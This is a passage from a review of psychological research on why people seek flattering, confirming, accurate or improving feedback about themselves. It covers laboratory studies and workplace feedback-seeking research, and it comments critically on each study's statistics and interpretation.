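In the second study, 48 pairs of roommates chose feedback they expected to receive from each other, and the pattern was the same. The main analysis may have covered very few of them, since the paper's tally of best qualities for this study lists only ten people. Students who asked for more favourable feedback had roommates who were keener to keep living with them. Swann and colleagues suggest that asking for criticism may put roommates off, but students may also ask for criticism when they can tell a roommate doesn't much like them.

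The third study separated the motives best. Twenty-six students met in groups of four, introduced themselves and rated one another. The experimenter then gave each student three false evaluations, supposedly from the other three students. One praised the student's best quality, one praised the worst quality, and one criticised the worst quality. For each pair of evaluators, the student then said which one they would rather spend time with.

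Some students chose between an evaluator who praised their best quality and one who criticized their worst. Both evaluators agreed with the student's self-view, so self-verification gave no reason to prefer either, and 22 of the 26 students chose the one who praised them. When one evaluator praised the best quality and the other praised the worst, the praise was equally flattering, and 22 again chose the evaluator who praised their best quality. When one evaluator criticized the worst quality and the other praised it, 16 chose the evaluator who criticized it and 10 chose the one who praised it.

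A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 about a third of the time. The students' ratings of how strongly they preferred one evaluator were a more sensitive measure, but that result also missed significance (p = .069). The study is therefore good evidence that people like praise better when it matches what they already think of themselves, but much weaker evidence that they would rather have criticism than praise they can't believe.

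The effect of topic seems to appear elsewhere too. Adolescents who chose feedback from a peer they didn't know were more likely to ask for negative feedback about a weakness than about a strength. But those with higher self-esteem also tended to ask for more positive feedback than those with lower self-esteem, so global self-esteem may matter more than it did among the Texas students. In *The self and identity negotiation* (2016), Swann goes further and claims that over a dozen replications "have left little doubt" that people with negative self-views seek negative feedback. That total is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes the 1989 studies, whose results were marginal, and Hixon and Swann's 1993 experiments, in which students with negative self-views did not reliably favour criticism.

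People also can't always choose the topic of feedback. Acquaintances form opinions of how likeable or dominant someone is without being asked. Swann and Pelham found that friends who thought poorly of a person on one quality tended to think poorly of them overall. So a person with many doubts about herself may have to choose between a friend who sees her as generally good and one who sees her as generally bad. Swann and colleagues believe she will often choose the second, although she would rather hear about her good points from someone who also knows the bad ones.

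### Being sure, and caring

If self-views matter because people use them to make predictions, contradicting one should disturb a person only if she relies on it. A woman who half suspects that she is shy has little reason to be disturbed when a friend calls her outgoing. But if she has planned her life around being shy, the same remark gives her reason to doubt that she knows herself.

The women in the first 1989 study rated how certain they were of each self-view and how important it was to them. Brett Pelham, who co-wrote the paper, analysed these ratings in his doctoral dissertation, which Swann and colleagues cite as evidence that people are more inclined to confirm self-views they are sure of. Swann and Pelham then tested the idea on college roommates in *Who Wants Out When the Going Gets Good?* (2002). Only students who were certain of their self-views, or considered them important,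 preferred roommates who confirmed them.

This result is useful because the students lived with the people they were judging, but it may not be independent of the earlier evidence. In 1989, Swann and colleagues cited an unpublished manuscript by Swann and Pelham with almost the same title as the 2002 article, so the article may report the data that the earlier claims partly relied on.

A preference that grows with certainty also fits Markant's suggestion that people who want accuracy start to doubt a source that contradicts them. Suppose that half of all roommates are perceptive and judge tidiness correctly 90% of the time, while the other half guess. A student thinks she is untidy, and her roommate calls her tidy. If she is 95% sure she is untidy, her estimate of the chance that her roommate is perceptive should fall from 50% to 22% under Bayes' rule. If she is only 60% sure, it should fall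 to 46%. The surer she is, the more reason she has to doubt her roommate's judgement, even if she has no wish to confirm her opinion of herself.

Swann and colleagues have two replies to objections like this. They argue that self-verification can't be a way to reduce uncertainty about oneself, because people do it most where they are least uncertain. This is right, and it counts against explaining the roommate result by self-assessment in Trope's sense. They also point out that people seek confirming feedback as well as confirming company, so they can't just be avoiding people who seem imperceptive. This is less convincing, since someone choosing whose feedback to read also has reason to pick a judge she trusts.

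The evidence on certainty also conflicts, since certainty made a difference among the roommates but not in the 1987 experiment with the one-way mirror. This may be partly because the 1987 students were reacting to a stranger's opinion that they hadn't asked for, while the roommates were deciding whom to live with. A firmly held self-view may matter more when someone has to live with a person who disputes it. But the credibility explanation predicts an effect of certainty in both experiments, so it still can't account for the 1987 result. No single explanation fits both results well.

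The evidence is clearer on what people do when they are unsure. In Trope and Ben-Yair's study, cadets asked for more test items on the ability they were less certain about. Together with the roommate study, this suggests that certainty moves people from self-assessment to self-verification, as Swann and Bosson hold. But the cadets and the roommates differed in almost everything else, so a single experiment that varied certainty and offered people both kinds of feedback would be a better test.

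The importance of an attribute is less clearly a reason for switching motives, because it seems to strengthen all of them. Swann and Pelham's students were more eager to have a self-view confirmed if they cared about it. Bayer and Gollwitzer (2005) name personal importance as one of the two things that matter most to self-enhancement, along with whether the feedback is favourable. So if you know that someone cares about being a good parent, you can expect her to react strongly to feedback about it, but you can't tell which feedback she will want.

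### Whether the trait can change

A person can act on bad news about a trait she can change, but if she can't change it, the news may only hurt. We would therefore expect people to be more willing to learn about their faults when they think the trait can be changed, and more eager to protect themselves when they think it is fixed.

In 1995, David Dunning tested whether people seek different feedback depending on whether they think an ability is modifiable. He used integrative orientation, the ability that Trope and Brickman had told their undergraduates about twenty years earlier. According to Dauenheimer, Stahlberg and colleagues (2002), in *Self-Enhancement, Self-Verification, or Self-Assessment?*, Dunning manipulated whether participants thought the ability was modifiable. Participants who believed it was modifiable sought information as self-assessment predicts, while those who believed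 it was both unmodifiable and important sought flattering information. Because Dunning created these beliefs himself, this is the best evidence that they cause the difference.

Dauenheimer and colleagues extended the question to feelings and beliefs as well as choices. At the University of Mannheim, 144 paid volunteers rated from 0 to 10 how assertive they were and how far their assertiveness could be changed. Ratings of 0 to 5 on either scale counted as low, and ratings of 7 to 10 counted as high. The volunteers then took a supposed assertiveness test, rating how well statements such as "Usually, my group members ignore my opinions" described them. The experimenter pretended to mark it and randomly told each person that they were in either the top 15% or the bottom 30% of the population.

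The table shows people's average mood (positive feelings minus negative ones) and their average rating of how accurate the result was, from 1 to 7. The accuracy figures in the last two rows are calculated from the overall averages, assuming groups of equal size.

| What people thought of their assertiveness | Mood after criticism | Mood after praise | Accuracy of criticism | Accuracy of praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
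| Low and fixed | −0.20 | 1.88 | 4.25 | 3.03 |
| High and fixed | 0.43 | 1.95 | 1.92 | 5.78 |
| Low and changeable | 0.65 | 1.83 | 3.61 | 4.53 |
| High and changeable | 0.93 | 1.94 | 2.12 | 5.78 |

Everyone felt better after praise, but criticism hurt people less if they thought they could change how assertive they were. After criticism, their average mood was 0.79, compared with 0.12 for people who thought their assertiveness was fixed. After praise, the two groups felt the same. This would make sense if people can console themselves that a low score is temporary.

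Unassertive people who thought assertiveness was fixed found criticism more accurate than praise, while those who thought it was changeable found praise more accurate. Dauenheimer and colleagues concluded that self-verification shapes what people believe about traits they see as fixed, and self-enhancement shapes what they believe about traits they see as changeable.

Modifiability changed the relative strength of the two motives, but both motives, or whatever produces these patterns, were present in both groups, so "governs" is too strong. Among people who thought assertiveness was fixed, the main effect of valence was about 1.3 points and the interaction with self-view about 5.1. Among those who thought it was changeable, the figures were about 2.3 and 2.7.

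Dauenheimer and colleagues' explanation of the shift is also odd. They argue that someone who can become more assertive will judge a low score inaccurate because her failure is only temporary. But a temporary failure is still a failure, and a person who expects to improve has less need to deny it. A simpler explanation may be that people who think they can change are less certain of their self-views, and so find praise easier to believe. The experimenters measured beliefs about modifiability instead of creating them, so differences in certainty could account for this part of the result. The "low" group also included people who rated their assertiveness at 5, the middle of the scale, so some of them had no negative self-view to confirm.

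Finally, participants rated two versions of a second test. One was new and would give no feedback, and the other was fully validated and would give immediate, diagnostic feedback. People who thought they could change preferred the test with feedback (5.82 against 4.48 out of 7), while those who thought they couldn't were nearly indifferent (4.86 against 4.71). Whether the first result had been good or bad made little difference, which fits self-assessment, since people seeking self-enhancement would have avoided more feedback after a bad score. But the test with feedback was also better validated, so some people may have preferred it for that reason. Those who thought they could change may also have wanted to know what to work on.

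Sedikides, Horton and Gregg (2007) cite this experiment for the claim that people self-enhance less on traits they believe they can modify. The claim is true of participants' moods and consistent with their choice of test, but the effect on their beliefs about accuracy was the opposite.

In a Japanese experiment, participants rated and chose among four forms of a task that differed, like tests E to H, in how much success and failure would reveal. The experiment compared abilities that people can control with abilities they can't. People who thought an ability important and useful liked a task more when either success or failure on it would reveal more. People who cared less about the ability avoided tasks on which failure would be revealing, but only when the ability was uncontrollable.

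This agrees with Dunning that people avoid bad news about what they can't change, but not about which people avoid it. Dunning's self-protective participants considered the ability important, while the Japanese participants who avoided bad news considered it relatively unimportant. The difference may arise because an ability can be important for practical reasons or only for pride. A man who wants to become a pilot benefits from finding out that his eyesight is poor, even though he can't improve it, because the answer will affect his plans, but he gains nothing from finding out if his eyesight matters only to his pride. The Japanese participants who wanted the truth considered the ability useful as well as important, and its usefulness may have made bad news worth having. Neither experiment separates usefulness from pride, so this is a guess.

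### A disorganised manager

Suppose a woman who has just begun to lead a team is certain that she is disorganised, unsure whether she is a good manager, and convinced that people can learn to manage. If she can choose the topic, she will probably ask first about something she knows she does well, such as her writing, rather than about her organisation or her management. The 1989 studies support this prediction better than any other prediction about her.

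If someone insists on discussing how organised she is, a woman who thinks she is disorganised will find criticism easier to believe than a compliment. She will tend to ask what goes wrong with her filing, and may prefer to hear from the colleague who has noticed the problem, but the 1989 results suggest that only a slight majority of people in her position would choose the critic. This tendency should be stronger if she thinks she was born disorganised, and weaker if she thinks a course would cure her. The criticism will still make her feel worse. If the colleague decides whether she keeps her job, the risk of rejection may make her prefer the compliment.

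She has no firm view of herself as a manager to defend, so she should want to find out how good she is. She will prefer an anonymous survey of her team to a reassuring word from a friend, and her belief that management can be learned should keep her interested even if the first survey goes badly. A bad result would also hurt her less than it would hurt someone who believes that good managers are born. If she came to believe that too but still cared about being a good manager, Dunning's result implies that she would start looking for good news instead.

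It is less clear what she will do when a member of her team says that nobody can ever find the project plan. The remark confirms what she already knows about her filing, but it is also evidence about the quality she is unsure of. The 1989 survey suggests that people keep their opinions of their different qualities fairly separate, so she may accept the point about her filing without noticing what the remark implies about the other quality.

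## What does the wish to improve add?

When Dauenheimer and colleagues offered people a second assertiveness test, those who thought they could become more assertive preferred a test with feedback, even after a bad first result. They may have wanted to know how assertive they were or to become more assertive. Self-assessment and self-improvement are hard to separate because both make people willing to hear bad news.

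### Knowing where you stand and knowing what to do

Self-enhancement, self-verification and self-assessment all concern what a person believes about herself. She could satisfy them with a flattering, stable or accurate opinion of her writing and write no better afterwards. But people also take lessons, practise and give up pleasures to improve themselves, which is the argument for a fourth motive, self-improvement. Sedikides and Hepper, in *Self-Improvement*, define it as a desire for feedback that could make a person better, such as useful criticism, constructive advice or a comparison with someone who does better.

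Suppose the woman with the essay can show it to one of two readers. An examiner who has marked thousands of essays will tell her only that she writes better than 40% of students. A friend who has never read another student's essay will show her that her third paragraph answers a question the essay hasn't yet raised. The examiner is the better choice for self-assessment, because the friend can't tell her how good she is. But if she wants self-improvement she should go to the friend, since she can't use the examiner's percentage to improve.

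Accuracy still matters to people who want to improve, since inaccurate feedback could lead them to waste time correcting faults they don't have. Gregg and colleagues find it hard to imagine how people could improve effectively without an accurate idea of where they stand. Trying to improve can also make people's self-knowledge more accurate, because pushing at the limits of an ability is one way to find them.

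Sedikides and Hepper's definition is broader than this example suggests, because it also includes feedback that simply shows a person is progressing well towards a goal. Such news is pleasant, so someone who wants it may only want to feel good. The same problem affects some of their evidence. In one experiment, people ranked seven patterns of income over five years, all with the same total. When the income was a wage, 83% preferred a rising pattern to a falling one, compared with 56% when it was rent. Sedikides and Hepper infer that people like improvement more when it reflects on themselves. This may be true, but a rising wage doesn't teach people how to work better.

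### What people say they find useful

Taylor, Neter and Wayment (1995), in *Self-evaluation processes*, studied which kinds of information serve which motive. In Sedikides and Hepper's summary, young adults said that past threats and failures were likely to make them want to improve. They said it was useful for improving to get feedback about the person they might become and to compare themselves with people who were doing better. Neither would be much use for self-enhancement in the short run, since a comparison with someone better is usually unflattering.

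A companion study found less difference between the motives. Wayment and Taylor (1995), in *Self-Evaluation Processes*, asked people how often they used eight types of information about their academic and social lives, and how useful each was for accuracy, self-enhancement and self-improvement. People said they used their own personal standards more often than objective information or comparisons with others, and rated them most useful for all three purposes. Personal standards are convenient because people can set them high when they want to improve and low when they want to feel good. Sedikides and Hepper add that people with low self-esteem said they relied more than others did on comparisons with people better than themselves when they wanted to improve.

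People also say they want feedback that will help them improve, but it is rarely what they want most. American and Chinese undergraduates rated positive feedback above feedback that was accurate, helped them improve or confirmed their views of themselves. A small sample of boys in custody for crimes generally wanted accurate feedback most and confirming feedback least, with positive and constructive feedback in between. People can easily give such answers when they aren't about to get feedback, so it is more informative to watch what they ask for while they work.

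### Best solutions and other people's scores

In two studies reported in *Effects of Task- and Ego-Achievement Goals on Information Seeking During Task Engagement*, Butler (1993) gave 188 college students problems to solve. Some students worked to master the task and others to prove their ability. After each problem, they could ask for the best solutions, objective information about how they had done, a comparison with other students, or nothing.

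Students who wanted to master the task asked for the best solutions more often than the others, and those who asked for them more did better afterwards. The students who wanted mastery asked how they compared with other students mainly on the later problems. Students who wanted to prove their ability asked for more comparisons, starting with the early problems. What they asked for also varied with their skill.

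The requests for best solutions are the clearest sign of self-improvement in these experiments. A best solution shows a student how to solve the next problem but not where she ranks, so under Trope's theory she has little reason to want it. She could still use it to judge her own answer, so self-assessment may also play a part. The students who asked for solutions performed better afterwards, perhaps because they learned something from them or because they were already the ones trying hardest.

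Butler concluded that both groups were assessing themselves, but that students who wanted mastery were also seeking self-improvement, while those who wanted to prove their ability were also seeking self-enhancement. This would explain why skill mattered in the second group, since a student who expects to compare well has more to gain from asking for a comparison. It also means that the same request can have different motives. A student who asks for a comparison at the end may want to check that her practice has worked, while one who asks at the start may hope to hear that she is ahead.

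People's goals also affect how they respond to comparative feedback. In *Feedback type as a moderator of the relationship between achievement goals*, a field experiment, 939 people did an online simulation of office work. Those who aimed to perform well responded more negatively to comparative feedback than those who aimed to master the task. They did not respond more negatively to feedback about the task itself.

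### When people can afford to hear about their faults

Criticism may hurt at first even if it helps people later. Sedikides and Hepper argue that people accept this hurt more readily when something has already made them feel good. They report that in a 1994 study by Trope and Neter, people who had just failed a test or been put in a bad mood preferred feedback on their strengths, while those who had succeeded or were in a good mood preferred feedback on their weaknesses.

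In a 2005 study, Kumashiro and Sedikides gave people a supposedly valid intelligence test, asked them to write about a relationship, and then told them all that they had done badly. People who had written about a close, happy relationship were more interested in further feedback on their intellectual shortcomings than people who had written about any other kind.

The effect varies between people. In another experiment, people with low self-esteem sought the most information about how they compared with others after they had succeeded, while people with high self-esteem sought the most after they had failed. Those with high self-esteem may have been looking for a comparison that would restore their pride, which would be self-enhancement.

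Experimenters can also prompt the wish to improve without offering people a choice. Green, Sedikides and two colleagues had people make sentences out of sets of jumbled words. For some people, most of the sets contained words such as "improved" and "aspirations". Everyone then took a personality test and read a list of things that they, or a stranger named Chris, would supposedly do. People usually forget unflattering predictions about their central traits, such as being too unreliable to finish an important project on time. Those who had unscrambled words about improvement remembered such predictions as well as flattering ones.

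These experiments show that people can become more open to criticism, but they separate self-improvement from self-assessment less clearly than Butler's does. A person who gets feedback on a weakness learns both where she stands and what to work on. She has to remember a criticism to act on it, but someone who only wanted the truth about herself would remember it too.

### Is useful feedback the feedback people like?

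If people wanted above all to improve, they should find a poor result at least as useful as a good one. But Anseel and Lievens (2006), in *Certainty as a moderator of feedback reactions*, found that people considered favourable feedback more useful. People's reactions depended mainly on how favourable the feedback was, not on what they already thought of themselves, and Anseel and Lievens concluded that self-enhancement dominates. They found little evidence that self-verification was stronger among people who were certain of their self-views, which agrees with the 1987 mirror experiment but not with Swann and Pelham's study of roommates.

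The general result fits Kwang and Swann's averages for feelings, in which self-enhancement was also ahead. The result for usefulness is more surprising. People may call feedback useful because it pleased them, in which case the ratings are weak evidence of what they would do with it. Butler's measure is better in this respect because she recorded what students asked for and how well they performed afterwards.

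Steelman and Rutkowski (2004), in *Moderators of employee reactions to negative feedback*, report the same reluctance in earlier studies of feedback at work. Those studies found that employees did not see unfavourable feedback as useful, even when its only purpose was to help them develop, and that it was not associated with willingness to change. In their own study, employees were more motivated to improve after unfavourable feedback when they found the source credible, the feedback was of high quality and the person giving it was considerate. So the wish to improve may depend as much on how someone gives criticism as on its content.

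### Self-enhancement by indirect routes

In their 1997 review chapter *Self Evaluation*, Constantine Sedikides and Michael Strube proposed that self-enhancement is the final aim and that the other three motives can serve it. They distinguished candid self-enhancement, which is open, from tactical self-enhancement, which is indirect.

The woman with the essay would enhance herself openly by showing it to a friend who likes everything. She could also do so tactically. If she believes she writes well, she can ask the examiner, because she expects an honest verdict to be a good one, or she can ask for confirmation of her view, which amounts to praise. She can also ask for criticism and work on her faults, so that she has better reason to be proud next year.

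Confirmation is harder to fit into the model when a person thinks badly of herself, because it is then bad news with no obvious reward. A defender of the model could say that she avoids an admirer because she expects to disappoint him, which would hurt more than a critic's low opinion does now.

People tend to think that they have improved over the years but don't see the same improvement in their acquaintances, and they criticize their past selves most on the traits they care about. Someone can therefore feel that she is getting better by lowering her opinion of her past self. Another problem for the model is why anyone works hard to improve when this easier route is open. The best answer within the model is that people can flatter themselves only as far as the facts allow, so real progress lets them think more highly of themselves.

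Sedikides, Gaertner and Cai (2015), in *On the Panculturality of Self-enhancement and Self-protection Motivation*, based their account of East Asian modesty on an extended version of the model. They argue that a person can criticise herself because she wants to think well of herself. They and Heine's side agree that the Japanese criticise themselves more, so that observation alone can't show which side is right.

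### Measuring all four wishes

If the other motives serve self-enhancement, we might expect people who want self-enhancement most to want the others more too. Gregg and colleagues collected the relevant data in 2011, but mainly to test their prediction that self-assessment would be linked to self-improvement, and self-verification to self-enhancement.

Four of the five samples were undergraduates at the University of Southampton, with 251, 102, 96 and 195 people. The fifth was a group of 40 internet volunteers who checked that the questions matched descriptions of the motives. Two questions measured each wish, one about what people like to hear and one about what they want to discover, both answered on a seven-point scale. The table shows the questions about hearing and how strongly the wishes correlated among 426 students from three of the samples.

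| Wish | "In general, I like to hear…" | Correlation with enhancement | Correlation with assessment | Correlation with verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | that I am a great person | | | |
| Self-assessment | the truth about me as a person | .02 | | |
| Self-verification | that I am the type of person I think I am | .37 | .27 | |
| Self-improvement | that I can be a better person | .01 | .58 | .11 |

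The two strongest correlations were the ones they had predicted. A model with four separate wishes also fitted the answers better than models with one or two, so the students distinguished between wanting the truth and wanting to improve. The wishes were moderately stable, with scores correlating between .29 and .56 over about seven months.

To test whether the answers predicted interest in feedback, they had 96 students build a bridge in pairs out of newspaper and sticky tape, then offered them four written reports on their problem-solving. Students who had scored high on self-improvement some days before were keener on a report about their potential (a standardised effect of .43). They were also keener on an honest assessment (.28), which the wish for self-assessment itself predicted less strongly (.19, not statistically significant). People who want to improve therefore seem to want the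 truth as well. But a report on someone's "potential" also sounds flattering, so it may not have been a pure test of self-improvement.

Students with higher self-esteem wanted self-verification more, with correlations of .47, .51 and .22 in three samples. Gregg and colleagues consider this a challenge to self-verification theory, which would have people protect a bad opinion of themselves as eagerly as a good one. They suggest that one of the main functions of self-verification is to serve self-enhancement. Another explanation is that people with high self-esteem tend to be surer of who they are, and Swann expects people to confirm the self-views they are sure of. Most of the students were confident, so for them the question about being the type of person they think they are is close to a question about praise. A decisive test would measure the correlation between wanting self-verification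 and wanting self-enhancement among people who think badly of themselves, because for them the two wishes conflict.

### Could any finding refute the model?

The near-zero correlations of self-enhancement with self-assessment (.02) and self-improvement (.01) seem to be evidence against the idea that people pursue truth and progress in order to think well of themselves. The authors reply that only the strongest links between motives will appear as differences between people, since people can enhance themselves without improving and can have other reasons to improve. That is reasonable, but it means that a strong correlation would have supported the model while a weak one does not count against it.

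The findings about mood raise the same difficulty. If people sought criticism only to feel proud later, those who already felt proud should need it less. But Trope and Neter found that success made people more interested in their weaknesses. Sedikides and Hepper may be right that this happens because success protects people from the pain of criticism. But unless the model specifies when protection matters more than need, it could explain either an increase or a decrease in interest after success.

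Some of the model's predictions could be proved wrong. The 2015 version implies that East Asians will promote themselves when custom permits it, and that their self-esteem will be as high as Westerners' on measures that don't rely on self-report. Its supporters report finding both. The model also implies that people won't seek criticism when they can expect no pride from it, now or later. As predicted, Dunning's participants sought flattering information about an important ability that they believed was fixed.

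A more direct test would offer people a choice between becoming better and thinking better of themselves. Suppose the woman can take one of two writing courses. The first will make her a much better writer but raise her standards so far that she will always think less of her work than she does now. The second will improve her writing slightly and leave her delighted with it. If she believes both descriptions and self-enhancement is her final aim, she should take the second. If she takes the first, a defender could reply that she did so because she would be proud of choosing it. The experimenter could check this by asking people beforehand how proud each choice would make them. The reply would fail if people who expected no pride from the first course still chose it.

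## Why do people ask for feedback at work, or avoid asking?

In most of the experiments described so far, people could learn about themselves without anyone important to them finding out, but at work, employees who want to know how they are doing often have to ask the manager who decides their pay. If they don't ask, they may hear very little, because managers seldom review performance formally more than once a year and people at every level are reluctant to give feedback informally.

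Ashford and Cummings (1983), in *Feedback as an individual resource*, proposed that employees seek feedback, either by asking for it (inquiry) or by watching for it (monitoring). A woman who has just given a presentation can ask her manager what he thought of it, or see whether he invites her to give the next one. Ashford and Cummings thought that employees weigh the value of feedback against the drawbacks of seeking it. A newcomer can learn a lot by asking colleagues what they think of his work, but he may worry that asking will make him look lost.

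### What asking can gain and cost

Ashford, Blatt and VandeWalle (2003), in *Reflections on the looking glass*, reviewed two decades of this research and sorted it by three motives. People with an instrumental motive want to achieve a goal, such as doing the job better. People with an ego motive want to protect or raise their opinion of themselves. People with an image motive want to control how others in the organisation see them.

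The new manager who is unsure whether she manages well could have all three motives. She might ask her boss for his opinion because the answer would help her run the team, or avoid asking because the answer could hurt. She might also avoid asking because it would show her boss that she doubts herself, even if he answered that she is excellent.

In *A self-motives perspective on feedback-seeking behavior*, Anseel, Lievens and Levy (2007) compared these motives with the four that social psychologists study. They reviewed 40 studies of feedback seeking in organisations, published between 1985 and 2006, and counted how often researchers appealed to each motive.

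| Motive in organisational research | Closest self-evaluation motive | Times mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental: reducing uncertainty | Self-assessment | 27 |
| Instrumental: performing better, reaching goals | Self-improvement | 21 |
| Ego | Self-enhancement | 14 |
| Image | Self-enhancement | 36 |
| None | Self-verification | 0 |

The instrumental motive combines two wishes that the experiments on self-improvement tried to separate. Organisational researchers had not studied self-verification at all.

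The image motive fits the self-motives worst. Anseel, Lievens and Levy put it under self-enhancement because they think that people who protect their image are ultimately trying to feel good about themselves. That may be true of some people, but an employee can also hide her doubts simply because her boss controls her salary, whatever she thinks of herself. Tasks such as Sedikides's, where nobody hears the answers, also involve no such motive.

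### Ten memos and two observers

Ashford and Northcraft (1992), in *Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize*, tested whether being watched stops people from asking for feedback. Sixty-seven undergraduates played a manager who had 30 minutes to answer ten office memos on a computer. After choosing a response to each memo, a student could request feedback from the computer. The feedback was a neutral paragraph on the implications of every possible response, whichever one the student had chosen.

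Some students worked alone in a cubicle. Others sat between two observers. A large screen behind them showed everything on their monitor except the feedback, which only the student received, on a printout. The experimenters told some of the observed students that the observers wanted to find out what kind of person the student was. They told the others that one observer was learning to run the study and the other was there in case the computer broke down.

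Students asked for feedback an average of 6.5 times out of ten when they were alone, 4.8 times in front of observers who were supposedly not judging them, and 3.8 times in front of observers who were. The observers could see that a student had asked but not what the answer said, so the students can't have been afraid of others reading bad news about them. Students who were watched were also more nervous about asking but no more anxious about the task itself, which makes it less likely that they skipped the feedback just to end an unpleasant half-hour sooner.

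The experimenters also varied how often students believed other people asked for feedback. Students who heard that others typically asked about nine times made 6.5 requests on average, and those who heard that others asked about once made 2.7. This had a larger effect than the observers did. Ashford and Northcraft concluded that a custom of asking does not stop people worrying about their image, because the observers still discouraged students who thought asking was common. But such a custom may reduce the worry. Hearing that others asked a lot cut the gap between working alone and being judged from about three and a half requests to about two and a half. With only about seven students in each condition, the experiment could not have reliably detected a change of that size.

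Students may also have been wrong about what observers think. In a second study, 312 managers at a college read a short story about a colleague called Bob, who asked either how his presentation had gone or for a copy of an article. When the story said Bob had a superior record, asking for feedback improved the managers' opinion of his character and prospects. In the 1980s Ed Koch, the mayor of New York, became famous for walking the streets and asking people how he was doing, which may have helped his image as much as the answers helped his administration.

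### Thirty years of correlations

The broadest evidence comes from *How are we doing after 30 years?* (Anseel, Beatty and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis of 69 articles. It included only studies of how often people sought feedback in a real or closely simulated workplace, and left out studies of which feedback people preferred or chose. Kwang and Swann's averages for feedback seeking, by contrast, came from people's ratings and choices of feedback.

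The table gives the main correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1. Anseel, Beatty and colleagues corrected them for imprecise measurement, so they are slightly larger than the uncorrected ones.

| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Correlation with seeking feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that feedback is valuable | 8 | .44 |
| Belief that feedback is costly to get | 10 | −.17 |
| Time in the organisation | 11 | −.19 |
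| Time in the job | 13 | −.15 |
| Age | 13 | −.13 |
| Uncertainty | 3 | −.12 |
| Unclear job role | 9 | .00 |
| Self-esteem | 4 | .04 |
| Confidence in doing the task | 5 | .21 |
| Goal of learning | 10 | .14 |
| Goal of proving one's ability | 7 | .20 |
| Frequent positive feedback | 4 | .23 |
| Frequent negative feedback | 3 | .26 |
| Job performance | 11 | .07 |

In their abstract, Anseel, Beatty and colleagues list high self-esteem as associated with seeking feedback, but the correlation of .04 is too small to support this. In the text they give a correlation of .46 for negative feedback, but that figure covers only asking for feedback and comes from a single study.

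The drawbacks of seeking feedback deterred people from asking for it (−.25) but not from watching for it (−.01). An unflattering conclusion should hurt a person's self-regard whether she hears it from her manager or infers it from his behaviour, but only asking shows other people that she wanted to know. This suggests that people avoid asking mainly to protect their image, as the memo experiment would predict. The evidence is not conclusive, because asking also takes more effort than watching, and the questionnaires about drawbacks may have focused on embarrassment.

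The correlations with earlier feedback are harder to interpret. Anseel, Beatty and colleagues think that employees look for more feedback after criticism because they want to correct their mistakes. But people who ask often will receive more feedback, both good and bad, which would produce both correlations even if criticism had no effect.

### Why don't uncertain employees ask more?

In the meta-analysis, uncertain employees sought slightly less feedback than others, and employees with unclear roles sought about as much as those with clear ones. These results don't support what organisational researchers had long believed, much as Trope did, that people seek feedback mainly to reduce uncertainty.

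The negative correlation is uncertain. Its published margin of error runs from −.22 to −.02, but this treats the 651 employees as the unit of analysis, the same mistake that made Kwang and Swann's results look too precise. With the three studies as the unit, the margin is at least as wide as −.38 to .14. The finding to explain is therefore the lack of a clear positive correlation.

Uncertainty may make people ask for feedback, and the answers may then make them less uncertain. This could partly explain why a survey that measures uncertainty and asking for feedback at the same time would find no relationship between them, or a negative one. Anseel, Beatty and colleagues favour this explanation and call for studies that follow employees over time.

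Researchers may also have measured the wrong kind of uncertainty. Trope and Ben-Yair's cadets were unsure of one ability, while employees who feel uncertain about their job in general may not know what to ask. Anseel, Lievens and Levy similarly recommend matching uncertainty about a specific self-view with feedback on that same self-view.

They also suggest that self-verification could explain the negative correlations in individual studies, including a 1986 field study by Ashford. If people go out of their way to confirm the self-views they are surest of, confident employees might ask for feedback more often than those who doubt themselves. This would fit Swann and Pelham's findings on roommates, but counting requests can't confirm it, because confident employees may just be hoping for praise.

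A simpler possibility is that uncertain employees have more to hide. Asking for feedback reveals doubt, and they may expect the question to sound worse coming from them than from a confident colleague.

The results for time in the organisation seem to support the uncertainty theory better, since newcomers know least and seek most feedback, but there is another possible explanation. Colleagues expect newcomers to ask, whereas a person who has done the job for ten years may feel that she ought to know by now. Seeking could therefore decline with experience because feedback becomes less useful or because asking for it becomes more embarrassing.

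### How often people ask, and what they ask for

Employees who wanted to prove their ability sought feedback at least as often as those who wanted to learn (.20 and .14). This surprised researchers who had expected the first group to avoid the risk of looking bad. Butler's experiments suggest that the two groups want different things when they ask, and a survey of 170 medical residents at a Dutch university hospital supports this. In that survey, conducted by Janssen and Prins and described by Anseel, Lievens and Levy, residents who wanted to learn sought more information that would help them improve and less that would flatter them. Residents who wanted to outdo others sought less information that would help them improve, and those who wanted to avoid looking incompetent sought more that would flatter them.

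Counting how often people ask for feedback may hide the effect of self-esteem in the same way. In three experiments in 2003, Bernichon, Cook and Brown measured participants' general self-esteem separately from their opinion of their own social competence. People with high self-esteem sought feedback that confirmed their opinion of their social competence, even when it was negative. People with low self-esteem sought positive feedback, even when it contradicted their opinion. This counts against the idea that people with low self-esteem look for criticism, but it fits the suggestion that people accept bad news more readily when they have other reasons to feel good about themselves.

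Seeking feedback has almost no correlation with job performance (.07), which is less surprising if people ask for such different things. Anseel, Lievens and Levy predicted that feedback would help employees who wanted accuracy or improvement, but could harm those who wanted praise or confirmation by turning their attention from the task to themselves. They based this on a meta-analysis by Kluger and DeNisi, who found that feedback does not reliably improve performance and argued that it often interferes when it draws attention to the self. This remains a prediction because most organisational researchers inferred motives from how often people asked for feedback. Dahling, O'Malley and Chau described their 2015 paper, *Effects of feedback motives on inquiry and performance*, as the first study to examine explicitly how motives affect the links between feedback seeking and performance at work.

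Other explanations for the weak correlation don't involve motives. Poor performers may ask more because they need to, which would hide any benefit they get from the answers. Managers may also give vague or useless replies, and hardly any of the studies in the meta-analysis looked at what managers said.

Asking for feedback may work better than watching for it. The correlation with performance was .13 for asking and −.03 for watching. Anseel, Beatty and colleagues treat this difference as reliable because, they say, the margins of error do not overlap, but their table shows a slight overlap (.05 to .21 for asking and −.12 to .06 for watching). The figure for watching also comes from only two studies.

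### Asking a machine

If employees avoid asking for feedback to protect their image, they should ask more when no other person is involved. Anseel, Lievens and Levy cite three studies from 1993 and 1994 in which people sought more feedback when they could request or receive it through a computer. In Ashford and Northcraft's experiment, a computer gave the feedback in every condition, and students asked most when they were alone with it. Those who asked less used the same computer and the same paragraphs while two people watched.

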